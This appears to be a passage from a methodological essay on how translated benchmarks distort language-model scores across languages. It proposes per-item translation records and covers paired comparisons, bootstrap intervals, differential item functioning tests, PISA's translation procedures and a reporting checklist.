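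*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of language models for use by the Dutch government, has a clearer rule. Its developers prefer benchmarks written in Dutch or translated with human verification. They use machine translations only when they can't find either, and they flag this for each quality they measure. These separate flags are more useful than a general note because readers can see which conclusions depend on machine translation.

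### What one label for a dataset hides

Even a perfect list of labels for whole datasets wouldn't help much if the questions within a dataset had different histories. Suppose an English benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 600 were written in English, 300 were translated from Spanish by people and 100 were translated from Korean by machine. A model gets 85% of the first group right, 80% of the second and 50% of the third. Its overall score is 80%, and readers who see only that score can't tell that the model did much worse on the questions translated from Korean. If the dataset is labeled "multiple", they can tell that the questions have different histories, but they still can't separate the groups.

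A single label for a dataset can also be inaccurate when only some of its translations have been reviewed. For *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), researchers used eTranslation, the European Commission's translation system, to translate two sets of English privacy policies into the EU's official languages. In a legal review of the French, German and Croatian versions, reviewers graded each problem by how much it could change the meaning. The published dataset includes the corrected policies. The label "machine translation and human revision" is therefore accurate for the French text but not for the Estonian, which was not part of the review.

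One label per language would solve that problem, but it wouldn't be enough for the version of Global MMLU that Yukhymenko and colleagues examined. In that version, people had corrected only about a fifth of Google's translations. A researcher who wanted to know whether the corrections changed models' scores would need to know which translations had been corrected.

Naming the translation system lets readers look for independent evidence of its quality. Ingimundarson and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced both Icelandic versions of ARC. In the 2024 WMT competition, human raters gave its English-to-Icelandic translations 81.9 out of 100, compared with 93.1 for human translators. But the two versions of ARC differed greatly in quality. The system had the same name in both cases, so the instructions or some other part of the process probably caused the difference. A good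 record therefore has to include the instructions and other details of the process as well as the system's name.

Corrections make scores hard to compare over time. GPT-5's French scores on MGSM changed greatly after the questions and scoring script were corrected, but a table could label both the old and new scores "MGSM, French". The registry proposed by Vintar and colleagues would give the date of a dataset's last revision, but the date doesn't show what changed. The worked example in MTEB's guide is more informative. The task's name ends in "v2", its description mentions that duplicates and overlap between training and test data were removed, and a code identifies the exact version of the files.

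The same details can get lost when a company reports a model's scores. A score labelled only "MMLU in German" could be based on a translation by professionals (MMMLU), DeepL (EU20), ChatGPT (Okapi) or Google Translate with partial corrections (Global MMLU). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published MMMLU scores, and readers can find out how those questions were translated because OpenAI has described the method. A company that translates its own test questions, or averages several benchmarks into one multilingual score, would have to describe its own method.

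### A record for each question

An invented example shows what a fuller record could contain. A German maths test has this question: "Anna kauft anderthalb Pfund Kirschen. Ein Kilo kostet 4 €. Wie viel bezahlt sie?" In everyday German, a *Pfund* is 500 grams, so Anna buys 750 grams and pays €3.00. A machine translates the first sentence as "Anna buys one and a half pounds of cherries". An English pound is about 454 grams, so the correct answer becomes €2.72, but the answer key still has €3.00. The English reads naturally, so a reviewer who doesn't compare it with the German could easily miss the problem. Three weeks later, a bilingual reviewer changes the weight to "750 grams".

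| Field | Entry for the English question | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | cherries-en, version 2 | The two English versions have different correct answers |
| Source item | cherries-de, version 1, with a fingerprint of the text | Anyone can compare the wording, and software won't pair the wrong questions |
| Source language | German | It gives the direction of translation |
| Intermediate language | None | Every further translation can add errors |
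| Method | Machine translation, then post-editing | Human and machine translations can produce different scores |
| System and version | Translator A, release 3.1, prompt 2, whole item in one request | One system can produce good and bad translations, depending on how people use it |
| Date | 12 March 2026 | Online services can change without changing their name |
| Extent of review | One bilingual reviewer compared the question and answer with the German | "Reviewed" alone could mean a quick look at a few items |
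| Localisation changes | "anderthalb Pfund" became "750 grams" | A change of this kind can alter the difficulty |
| Revision history | 3 April 2026: "one and a half pounds" replaced; answer key unchanged | Scores on versions 1 and 2 aren't comparable |

A model may fail the German question but solve the English one because the English version no longer tests knowledge of how much a *Pfund* weighs. The entry under localisation changes shows readers this difference. Without the record, they might conclude that the model's German is weak.

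The record should cover the question, the answer options and the reference answer, because developers sometimes translate them separately. For a human translation, the system field would hold the translator's role and working languages. A name isn't necessary, and many translators may prefer not to have theirs published. A note on how the developers know an entry is true would also help. The signed declaration and vendor's check behind MGSM are stronger evidence than the word "human" alone, as the doubts about Belebele's Icelandic version show.

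### Cases that are hard to classify

Some exams, such as PISA, have source versions in more than one language. A translator could work from PISA's English version, its French version or both, so the source field should accept more than one entry. The English version itself is harder to label, because the writer may have drafted a question in English, French or a third language, and the published test doesn't show which. An accurate entry would be "issued in English and French; language of first draft unknown".

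"Official" describes a text's legal standing, so an official version may still be a translation. The English version of Poland's medical exam, for example, is official but was translated from Polish. Le and colleagues similarly count English versions of their policy documents issued by an official body or an established translator separately from machine translations, but do not treat them as originals.

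Many older questions have no known origin. An English physics question on a revision website might be a translation from Russian, or a Russian version might be a translation of it. The record needs separate values for "not translated", "unknown" and "nobody has checked". If a database treats a blank as "not translated", the least documented questions will all count as native, and the native group in any comparison with translated questions will include translations too.

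Software can mislabel round-trip translations as native questions. Lin and colleagues' back-translated questions went from English to Chinese and back to English, so a program that compares the source language with the language of the test would find English in both fields and label the questions native. Recording Chinese as the intermediate language prevents this. For a longer chain, it would be better to keep one record for each translation step, linked to the text that was translated. The MGSM problems that Google translated from Telugu into English would then have two records, one for the human translation into Telugu and one for Google's translation back.

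Rewriting a question within the same language does not count as translation. When DeepSeek made translated Chinese questions sound more natural, they remained translations from English. The rewrite belongs in the revision history.

### Recovering a missing status

A classifier may not fill in missing translation records reliably, even though translated text has recognisable features. The one in *Translation Deserves Better* put some questions in its human-like group, although all the questions were machine translations. The grouping was useful for studying style, but many of its labels would have been wrong as a record of the questions' origin.

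Benchmark questions are also hard for any classifier to judge. Many are only a sentence or two long, which leaves little evidence. A classifier trained on the output of older translation systems may not recognise a recent language model's translations. Human editing may also remove the most obvious signs of translation.

When translations are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier is wrong about many of the questions it flags as translated. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of translated questions and 90% of native ones, and a benchmark has 100 translated questions among 1,000. It will flag 90 of the translated questions and also 90 of the 900 native ones. Removing every flagged question would therefore discard as many native questions as translated ones.

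The same classifier could still give a useful estimate for the whole benchmark. If *t* is the true share of translated questions, the share it flags is

*f* = 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = (*f* − 0.1) / 0.8.

In the example, it flags 18% of the questions, and the formula gives the correct share of 10%. The formula assumes that each error rate is the same on the new benchmark as on the texts used to measure it. The rates may well differ for another subject or translation system, and the estimate could then be far off.

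Finding the original question is better evidence. A researcher can translate the item into a likely source language and search for a close match in older benchmarks or published exams. A match shows that the two are related, and publication dates may show which came first, but the search works only if the original is public. Errors can also reveal a translation. In a list of countries in Belebele, the Icelandic version has *kalkúnn*, the bird, which makes sense only as a translation of the English word "turkey". This is convincing evidence of careless translation from English and fairly good evidence of machine translation, but only for one answer option. These methods are most useful for finding doubtful cases. The right entry for such a case is "probably translated", with the reason, until someone can ask the people who made the dataset.

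### Whether the records are worth the cost

Ten fields per question may seem like too much work to ask for, since many datasets on Hugging Face have an empty card or none at all. A team working on a language with few translators might also reasonably prefer to spend its money on more questions.

Most of the fields take almost no extra work if developers fill them in while they translate. When a program sends 1,000 questions to a translation system, it already has the identifiers, the languages, the system's name, the prompt and the date, and it can save them with the output. Developers can also store shared entries once and list only the exceptions. A person has to record only the review, the localisation changes and the revision history. If an editor spends three minutes checking a question and ten seconds noting what they did, the record adds less than 6% to the editing time. These times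 are illustrative, but noting a change should normally take much less time than deciding to make it.

There is some evidence that developers will accept compulsory records. Enevoldsen and colleagues required metadata and a review for every new task, and still collected more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Contributors earned points that counted towards authorship of the paper, an incentive that other projects may lack. The records describe whole tasks, so the result doesn't show that people would keep a record for each question.

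The objection is stronger for existing benchmarks. The translators may have left the project, and nobody may remember which version of the translation system they used. Reconstructing ten fields for each of MMLU's 14,042 questions in dozens of languages would be slow, and many entries would be guesses. For those benchmarks, it makes more sense to mark the missing facts as unknown and start a revision history with the next correction.

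A team that can't record everything should start with the facts that nobody can recover later, such as which release of a translation system produced the text, what instructions the system had, and whether anyone checked the result. Localisation changes are less urgent to record, because a bilingual reader can still find them years later if both texts survive and are linked.

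## Which comparisons of scores across languages are sound?

Knowing how developers translated a test matters most when someone compares two scores. Four kinds of comparison are common, and they differ in what must match for the comparison to be sound.

| Comparison | Example | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in one language | Is model A or model B better in Thai? | Both models answer the same version of the same items |
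| One model in two languages | Is model A weaker in Thai or in Hindi? | The items are parallel, and the two translations are of the same kind and quality |
| The language gaps of two models | Does model A lose more than model B between English and Thai? | Both models answer the same items in both languages |
| Averages over many languages | Which model is better outside English? | The languages, the tasks and the mix of translation methods |

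### Two models in one language

Comparing two models on the same translated test depends least on the quality of the translation. If a Thai item has a badly worded option, both models get the same option. The evaluator has to know that both scores come from the same translation, revision and scoring script, but doesn't need to know who translated the test. Two published scores for "MMLU in German" may come from different translations, because several German translations of MMLU exist.

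Translation faults don't always affect models equally. Suppose translation changed the meaning of 10 of 100 Thai items, but the answer key still follows the English. Model A reads Thai well, so it answers the questions as worded and loses those ten points. Model B has memorised the English items and gives the expected answers, so it may score higher because of the errors. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since *MultiLoKo*'s ranking of models hardly changed when Google Translate replaced the human translators, but they are still possible between two models with similar scores.

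Developers sometimes cut a benchmark down to its most informative items to save money, but the shorter version may rank models less accurately in languages other than the one used to choose the items. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items using models' results in one language, then tested that half on other models. On Global MMLU, the median correlation between those models' rankings on the chosen half and on the full test was 1.00 (the same order) in that language and 0.88 in other languages. An evaluator who wants to compare models in Thai should therefore use Thai results to choose the items.

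### One model in two languages

The translations themselves can affect which language looks weaker, so a ranking of languages can change when machine-translated items are excluded. Averaged over all the parallel items, the 25 decision models that Du and colleagues tested scored 7.8 points lower in Tamil than in English and 7.3 points lower in Swahili. On the human-translated items alone, the losses were 6.8 points in Tamil and 8.8 in Swahili. Malay had the smallest loss of the 13 languages on the full set (1.6 points), but four languages had smaller losses than Malay on the human-translated items.

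Using only human translations doesn't fully solve the problem, because different languages have them for different benchmarks. Comparing languages within a single benchmark can also mislead. Taken at face value, scores on PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, suggest that the models cope better with Swahili than with German. The models lost 2.0 to 8.7 points in Chinese, French, German and Spanish, for which PAWS-X has human translations, but at most 1.5 points in the nine languages, including Swahili and Thai, for which Du and colleagues used an LLM to translate the questions.

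To compare Thai scores with Hindi scores, an evaluator needs to know the source language, the method, the translator or system, and the extent of review for both translations. Even if these details match, the translations may differ in quality, because good translators are easier to find for some languages than for others. When one of the two languages is English, its items are usually the originals, and only the other language's items are translated. The score gap then always includes some effect of translation.

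That effect can be large. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) presents a newly checked translation of an AI agent benchmark into five languages. Agents' success rates were up to 32.7% higher on it than on minimally translated versions. The best result came within 3.1% of English, but many large gaps remained. The 32.7% increase is the most extreme case and does not show how much minimal translation usually distorts scores.

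Even with good translations, score differences between languages can be unreliable when a test has few questions. On the official PISA translations, Sapenov and Savelka found that GPT-5.1 without reasoning scored 76.8% in English and 84.8% in Hungarian. With only 25 questions, that eight-point difference amounts to two questions. If such differences reflected a model's command of each language, languages with low reading scores should also tend to have low maths scores. Across the 43 languages, the correlation between reading and maths scores was 0.21 for Claude and −0.32 for GPT. Most of the differences between individual languages are therefore probably noise or quirks of particular questions.

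### The language gaps of two models

Two of the decision models come from the same developer. Jeffan-27B-1211, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, scored 15.0 points lower in Tamil than in English, while Jeffan-31B-1710, built on Google's Gemma 4, scored 3.0 points lower. Both answered the same items in both languages. If faults in the Tamil translation lowered each model's score by two points, the losses without those faults would be 13.0 and 1.0, and the difference between them would still be 12 points. An evaluator can therefore compare the two losses without knowing how much the translation lowers scores, as long as it lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

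The wider results support the comparison. All eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The difference existed before the models were fine-tuned to make decisions, since the original Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points and the original Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Faults in the translation could explain this pattern only if they hurt Qwen3.8 far more than the other models. It is much more likely that Qwen3.8 is weak in Tamil.

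Comparing gaps is riskier when the models' English scores are far apart. In an invented example, model A falls from 95% in English to 90% in Thai, and model B falls from 60% to 50%. B has lost twice as many percentage points. But psychometric models usually work with log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. On that scale, A has lost 0.75 and B only 0.41. Neither scale is wrong, so an evaluator shouldn't claim that one model has the larger gap when the two scales give different answers. The problem is small for the decision models, whose overall English scores all lie between 87.1% and 91.4%.

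### Averages over many languages

The decision-model results show that an average gap depends on how the developers translated the items. The table splits the non-English parallel items by who or what translated them and multiplies each group's share by its gap. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a hypothetical benchmark translated mostly by LLMs.

| Translator | Gap | Actual share | Contribution | Invented share | Contribution |
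|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −4.1 | 64% | −2.62 | 30% | −1.23 |
| Machine, used by the datasets' developers | −5.3 | 15% | −0.80 | 10% | −0.53 |
| LLM, used by Du and colleagues | −0.6 | 21% | −0.13 | 60% | −0.36 |
| All | | 100% | −3.5 | 100% | −2.1 |

Both calculations use the same models, but the average loss falls from 3.5 points to 2.1 because the mix of translations is different. A company could report the smaller figure and appear to have a better multilingual model.

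Du and colleagues also report an average of −3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to −3.0. They weighted 19 families of benchmarks equally instead of weighting by items, so the close match with the table is partly luck.

The same arithmetic can't correct the average, for example by treating the −4.1 for human translations as the true figure, because the three groups contain different tasks and languages. Roughly a quarter of the LLM-translated items come from When2Call, which tests whether a model uses software tools at the right times. Models lost only 0.5 points on it, and without a human translation we can't tell whether they would have lost more with one. On SIB-200, which tests whether a model can identify the topic of a text, people did all the translating and models lost just 0.1 points. The −4.1 and −0.6 therefore reflect differences between tasks as well as between translators.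 The calculation shows that the mix can matter, but we can't use it to work out the result for a mix that nobody has tested.

Averages also hide differences between models in individual languages. The decision model karpo-decision-31B lost 3.3 points on average, and Jeffan-27B-1211 lost 3.5. In Tamil, they lost 3.7 and 15.0 points respectively. A company with Tamil-speaking customers would learn very little from the averages. Anyone who publishes an average should at least list the languages, give the share of items for each translation method and explain how the average weights them.

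### A safety score in Swahili and Tamil

The risk is greatest when a comparison seems to answer an important question. On tasks that involve recognising harmful requests and toxic text, the 25 models lost 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, so a reader could easily conclude that they are safer in Tamil.

People translated the toxicity items into Swahili, and an LLM translated them into Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to this, which is plausible, but they didn't test both kinds of translation in both languages. The labels may also be partly responsible. Even in English, the models' answers matched the labels on only 56.6% of the items in RTP-LX, the main toxicity benchmark. In Swahili, accuracy was 37 points lower, at about 20%. If the task is simply to judge whether a text is toxic, that is far worse than guessing and would suggest that many labels don't fit the Swahili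 text, perhaps because a translator softened an insult or chose a stronger one.

The two averages don't cover the same benchmarks either. Models lost only 1.1 points on SEA-SafeguardBench, which is for Southeast Asian languages and so should count towards the Tamil average but not the Swahili one. But Tamil looks like a problem on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of harmful requests that Du and colleagues had the LLM translate into five languages. Models lost 6.8 points in Tamil and between 0.9 and 1.9 in the other four.

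Accuracy alone also doesn't measure safety, because a model loses accuracy both when it blocks harmless Tamil messages and when it lets threats through, but only the second mistake is dangerous. A proper comparison would need the same items in both languages, two translations of each item, labels checked by native speakers, and separate counts of the two kinds of mistake.

### Two translations and separate scores

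Using two translations shows how much a score depends on the translator. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose items that cover the tasks of interest, and correct any faults in the source text.
2. Have two translators, or a person and a system, translate every item independently. Each should see the whole item, including the options.
3. Run every model on the source items and on both translations, with the same prompt and scoring script.
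4. Report the language gap separately for each translation.

If the two gaps are close, the choice of translator probably doesn't matter much. If they're far apart, as they were in the paired test of Belebele in Tamil (15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the LLM's), the gap is best reported as a range. Similar gaps don't prove that both translations are good, since both translators can misread an ambiguous English sentence in the same way.

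Translating every item twice is expensive. Translating only a random sample of items twice in each language and task would cost less, and would show whether one method gives consistently higher scores, but not which items outside the sample are faulty.

Existing benchmarks usually have only one translation per item, but an evaluator can still report separate scores for each translation status, with the number of items in each group. The fairest comparison uses only the tasks for which both languages have the same kind of translation. For Swahili and Tamil, this means leaving out RTP-LX, the toxicity task, until someone produces matching translations. Reweighting the groups works only where they overlap. It cannot show how models would score on human translations of When2Call, because none exist.

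### Resampling whole items

Suppose a model answers 100 items in English and Thai. It gets 82 right in both languages, eight only in English, three only in Thai and seven in neither. Its scores are 90% and 85%, so the gap is −5 points. To see how far this might depend on the choice of items, an evaluator can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Put each item's English and Thai results on one row.
2. Draw 100 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
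3. Calculate the gap on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

The paired interval for this example is about −11 to +1. Treating the English and Thai results as two unrelated tests would widen it to roughly −14 to +4, because that ignores the fact that the same items tend to be easy in both languages. With 400 items and the same proportions, the paired interval would narrow to about −8 to −2 and exclude zero.

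When several models answer the same items, all their results for an item should stay on that item's row. If three models fail the same badly translated question, their failures are evidence about only one question. In their back-translation test, Lin and colleagues found a loss in five of six combinations of model and benchmark and no change in the sixth. If the five were independent, the probability that they all changed in the same direction by chance would be 3%. They rejected that calculation because the combinations shared items and methods, and resampled 296 items instead.

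Resampling accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. If one translator produced the whole Thai version, that translator's habits affect every resample. A narrow interval around a score gap therefore does not show what the gap would have been with a different translator.

### Testing single items

A test for differential item functioning adds one term, Δb, to the psychometric formula that Dhar and colleagues used. The chance of a correct answer in Thai becomes

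P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b − Δb)),

where b is the item's difficulty in English and Δb is its extra difficulty in Thai. An item that works equally well in both languages has a Δb of zero.

An evaluator finds Δb by subtracting the anchors' average shift in difficulty from the item's own shift. The anchors are the items whose difficulty rank varies least across languages.

| Items | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Thai | Shift | Δb |
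|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (average) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item A | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item B | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Item A is harder in Thai, but only by as much as the anchors are, so it passes. Item B is harder by 1.1 logits more than the anchors are. A model with a 50% chance of solving it in English would have a chance of only 1 / (1 + e^1.1), or 25%, in Thai. A bilingual reader should look at item B first.

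The evaluator also has to check whether a shift of 1.1 could be due to chance, which depends on the number of models. If every model has an even chance of solving the item, the standard error of the shift is about 0.28 with 100 models and 0.89 with ten. The shift is clear with 100 models but not with ten, so a team testing three or four can't use this method. Many open models are fine-tuned versions of the same few originals, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated ones, and the usual standard errors are too small.

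For MGSM, Dhar and colleagues used 63 items as anchors and tested the other 187. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would flag about nine items even if none had shifted, so they applied a standard correction for multiple tests. They flagged 48.3% of the 187 items, which would be about 36% of the whole benchmark if none of the anchors had shifted.

Their results by subject are harder to interpret. In Global MMLU, the test flagged 45.1% of items in science, technology and maths subjects, but only 23.5% in the humanities. But by another measure in the paper, the order of difficulty was more stable across languages in science than elsewhere. This may be because shifts are easier to detect in items that some models solve and others fail, and many humanities items may have been so easy that most models solved them.

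The method also misses translation problems that affect every item equally. If a translator makes every Thai item slightly clumsy, the anchors become harder along with the rest, and subtracting their shift removes the effect. The translation could then lower every model's score without the test flagging any items. Comparing two translations can reveal this problem.

### How school testing handles translation

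International school tests have dealt with these problems for decades. For PISA 2022, the OECD provided source versions in English and French so that countries could produce two independent translations, which a third person then combined into one. Independent experts who were native speakers of the language of instruction and knew about education systems checked each national version against one or both sources. Few AI benchmarks have a comparable process.

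PISA's translation procedure is becoming more automated. cApStAn, a language services company that verified more than 24 million words in 52 languages for PISA 2025, will supply an automated translation in every PISA language for the 2029 round. More than 90 national teams will work in an online translation editor. If they start from the automated drafts, they will be post-editing, and "PISA translation" may not mean the same thing in 2029 as it did in 2022.

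Checking the wording is only part of the work. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines in six categories: preconditions (three), test development (five), confirmation (four), administration (two), scoring and interpretation (two), and documentation (two). A benchmark developer who only hires excellent translators has dealt with just one of these categories, test development.

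AI evaluation differs from school testing, and some of the differences favour AI evaluation. A pupil normally takes PISA in one language, so researchers have to compare different groups of pupils. With AI, researchers can test the same model in every language, which makes the paired methods possible. Trying out a new item on 100 models is also much cheaper than a field trial in schools.

Other differences make AI evaluation harder. A model may have seen the English item that the translator started from, so leftover English phrasing could help it answer. Such phrasing is unlikely to help a pupil in Finland, who usually hasn't read thousands of English exam questions. National samples of pupils also represent a known population, whereas the models in a study are those that happened to be available. An item that works well for them may not work for next year's models.

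AI benchmarks can also differ from school tests in purpose. PISA compares what pupils have learned, so a maths question that is hard because of its language is faulty. For someone evaluating an AI model, difficulty with the language may be what the test should reveal. A school tester would probably replace any item flagged for differential item functioning, even a well-translated one. An evaluator who did the same in Swahili could make the models look better at the language than they are. Evaluators should therefore have flagged items checked by a reader who can tell a bad translation from a good one that exposes a real weakness, and remove only the badly translated items.

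### A reporting checklist

Lin and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for papers that use translated benchmarks. They name the checklist's three topics but don't print the checklist itself, so the middle column of the table is based on how they reported their own results.

| Topic | What to report | Example from their study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator scope | What differs between the versions compared, and what else could explain a difference in scores | Back-translation removes traces of English but can also add errors |
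| Parser fragility | How many answers the scoring script could read, for each model and version | For GPT-5.4-mini, 82.5% in Chinese and 86.4% in English |
| Subgroup contrasts | Results for each group of models, and whether they depend on one model | An apparent difference between English-centred and Chinese-tuned models disappeared after a bug fix |

The second topic is the most useful addition, because even a perfect record of the translation wouldn't include it. Suppose a model gets 80% of its readable answers right in both languages, and the script marks unreadable answers as wrong. If its answers were unreadable as often as GPT-5.4-mini's, it would score 69.1% in English and 66.0% in Chinese. This gap of about three points, with no difference in ability, is larger than the average loss Lin and colleagues found from back-translation.

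The first topic concerns careful wording, but it would prevent some common mistakes, such as attributing the difference between scores on a Chinese exam and a translated American one to translation. The third topic helps prevent conclusions that depend on one unusual model.

None of the checklist's three topics covers who translated the items or how. A team could complete the checklist for the safety tasks without mentioning that people translated the Swahili toxicity items and an LLM translated the Tamil ones. The checklist needs a fourth topic, the number of items translated by each method in each language and task. A developer could count these automatically from item-level records.
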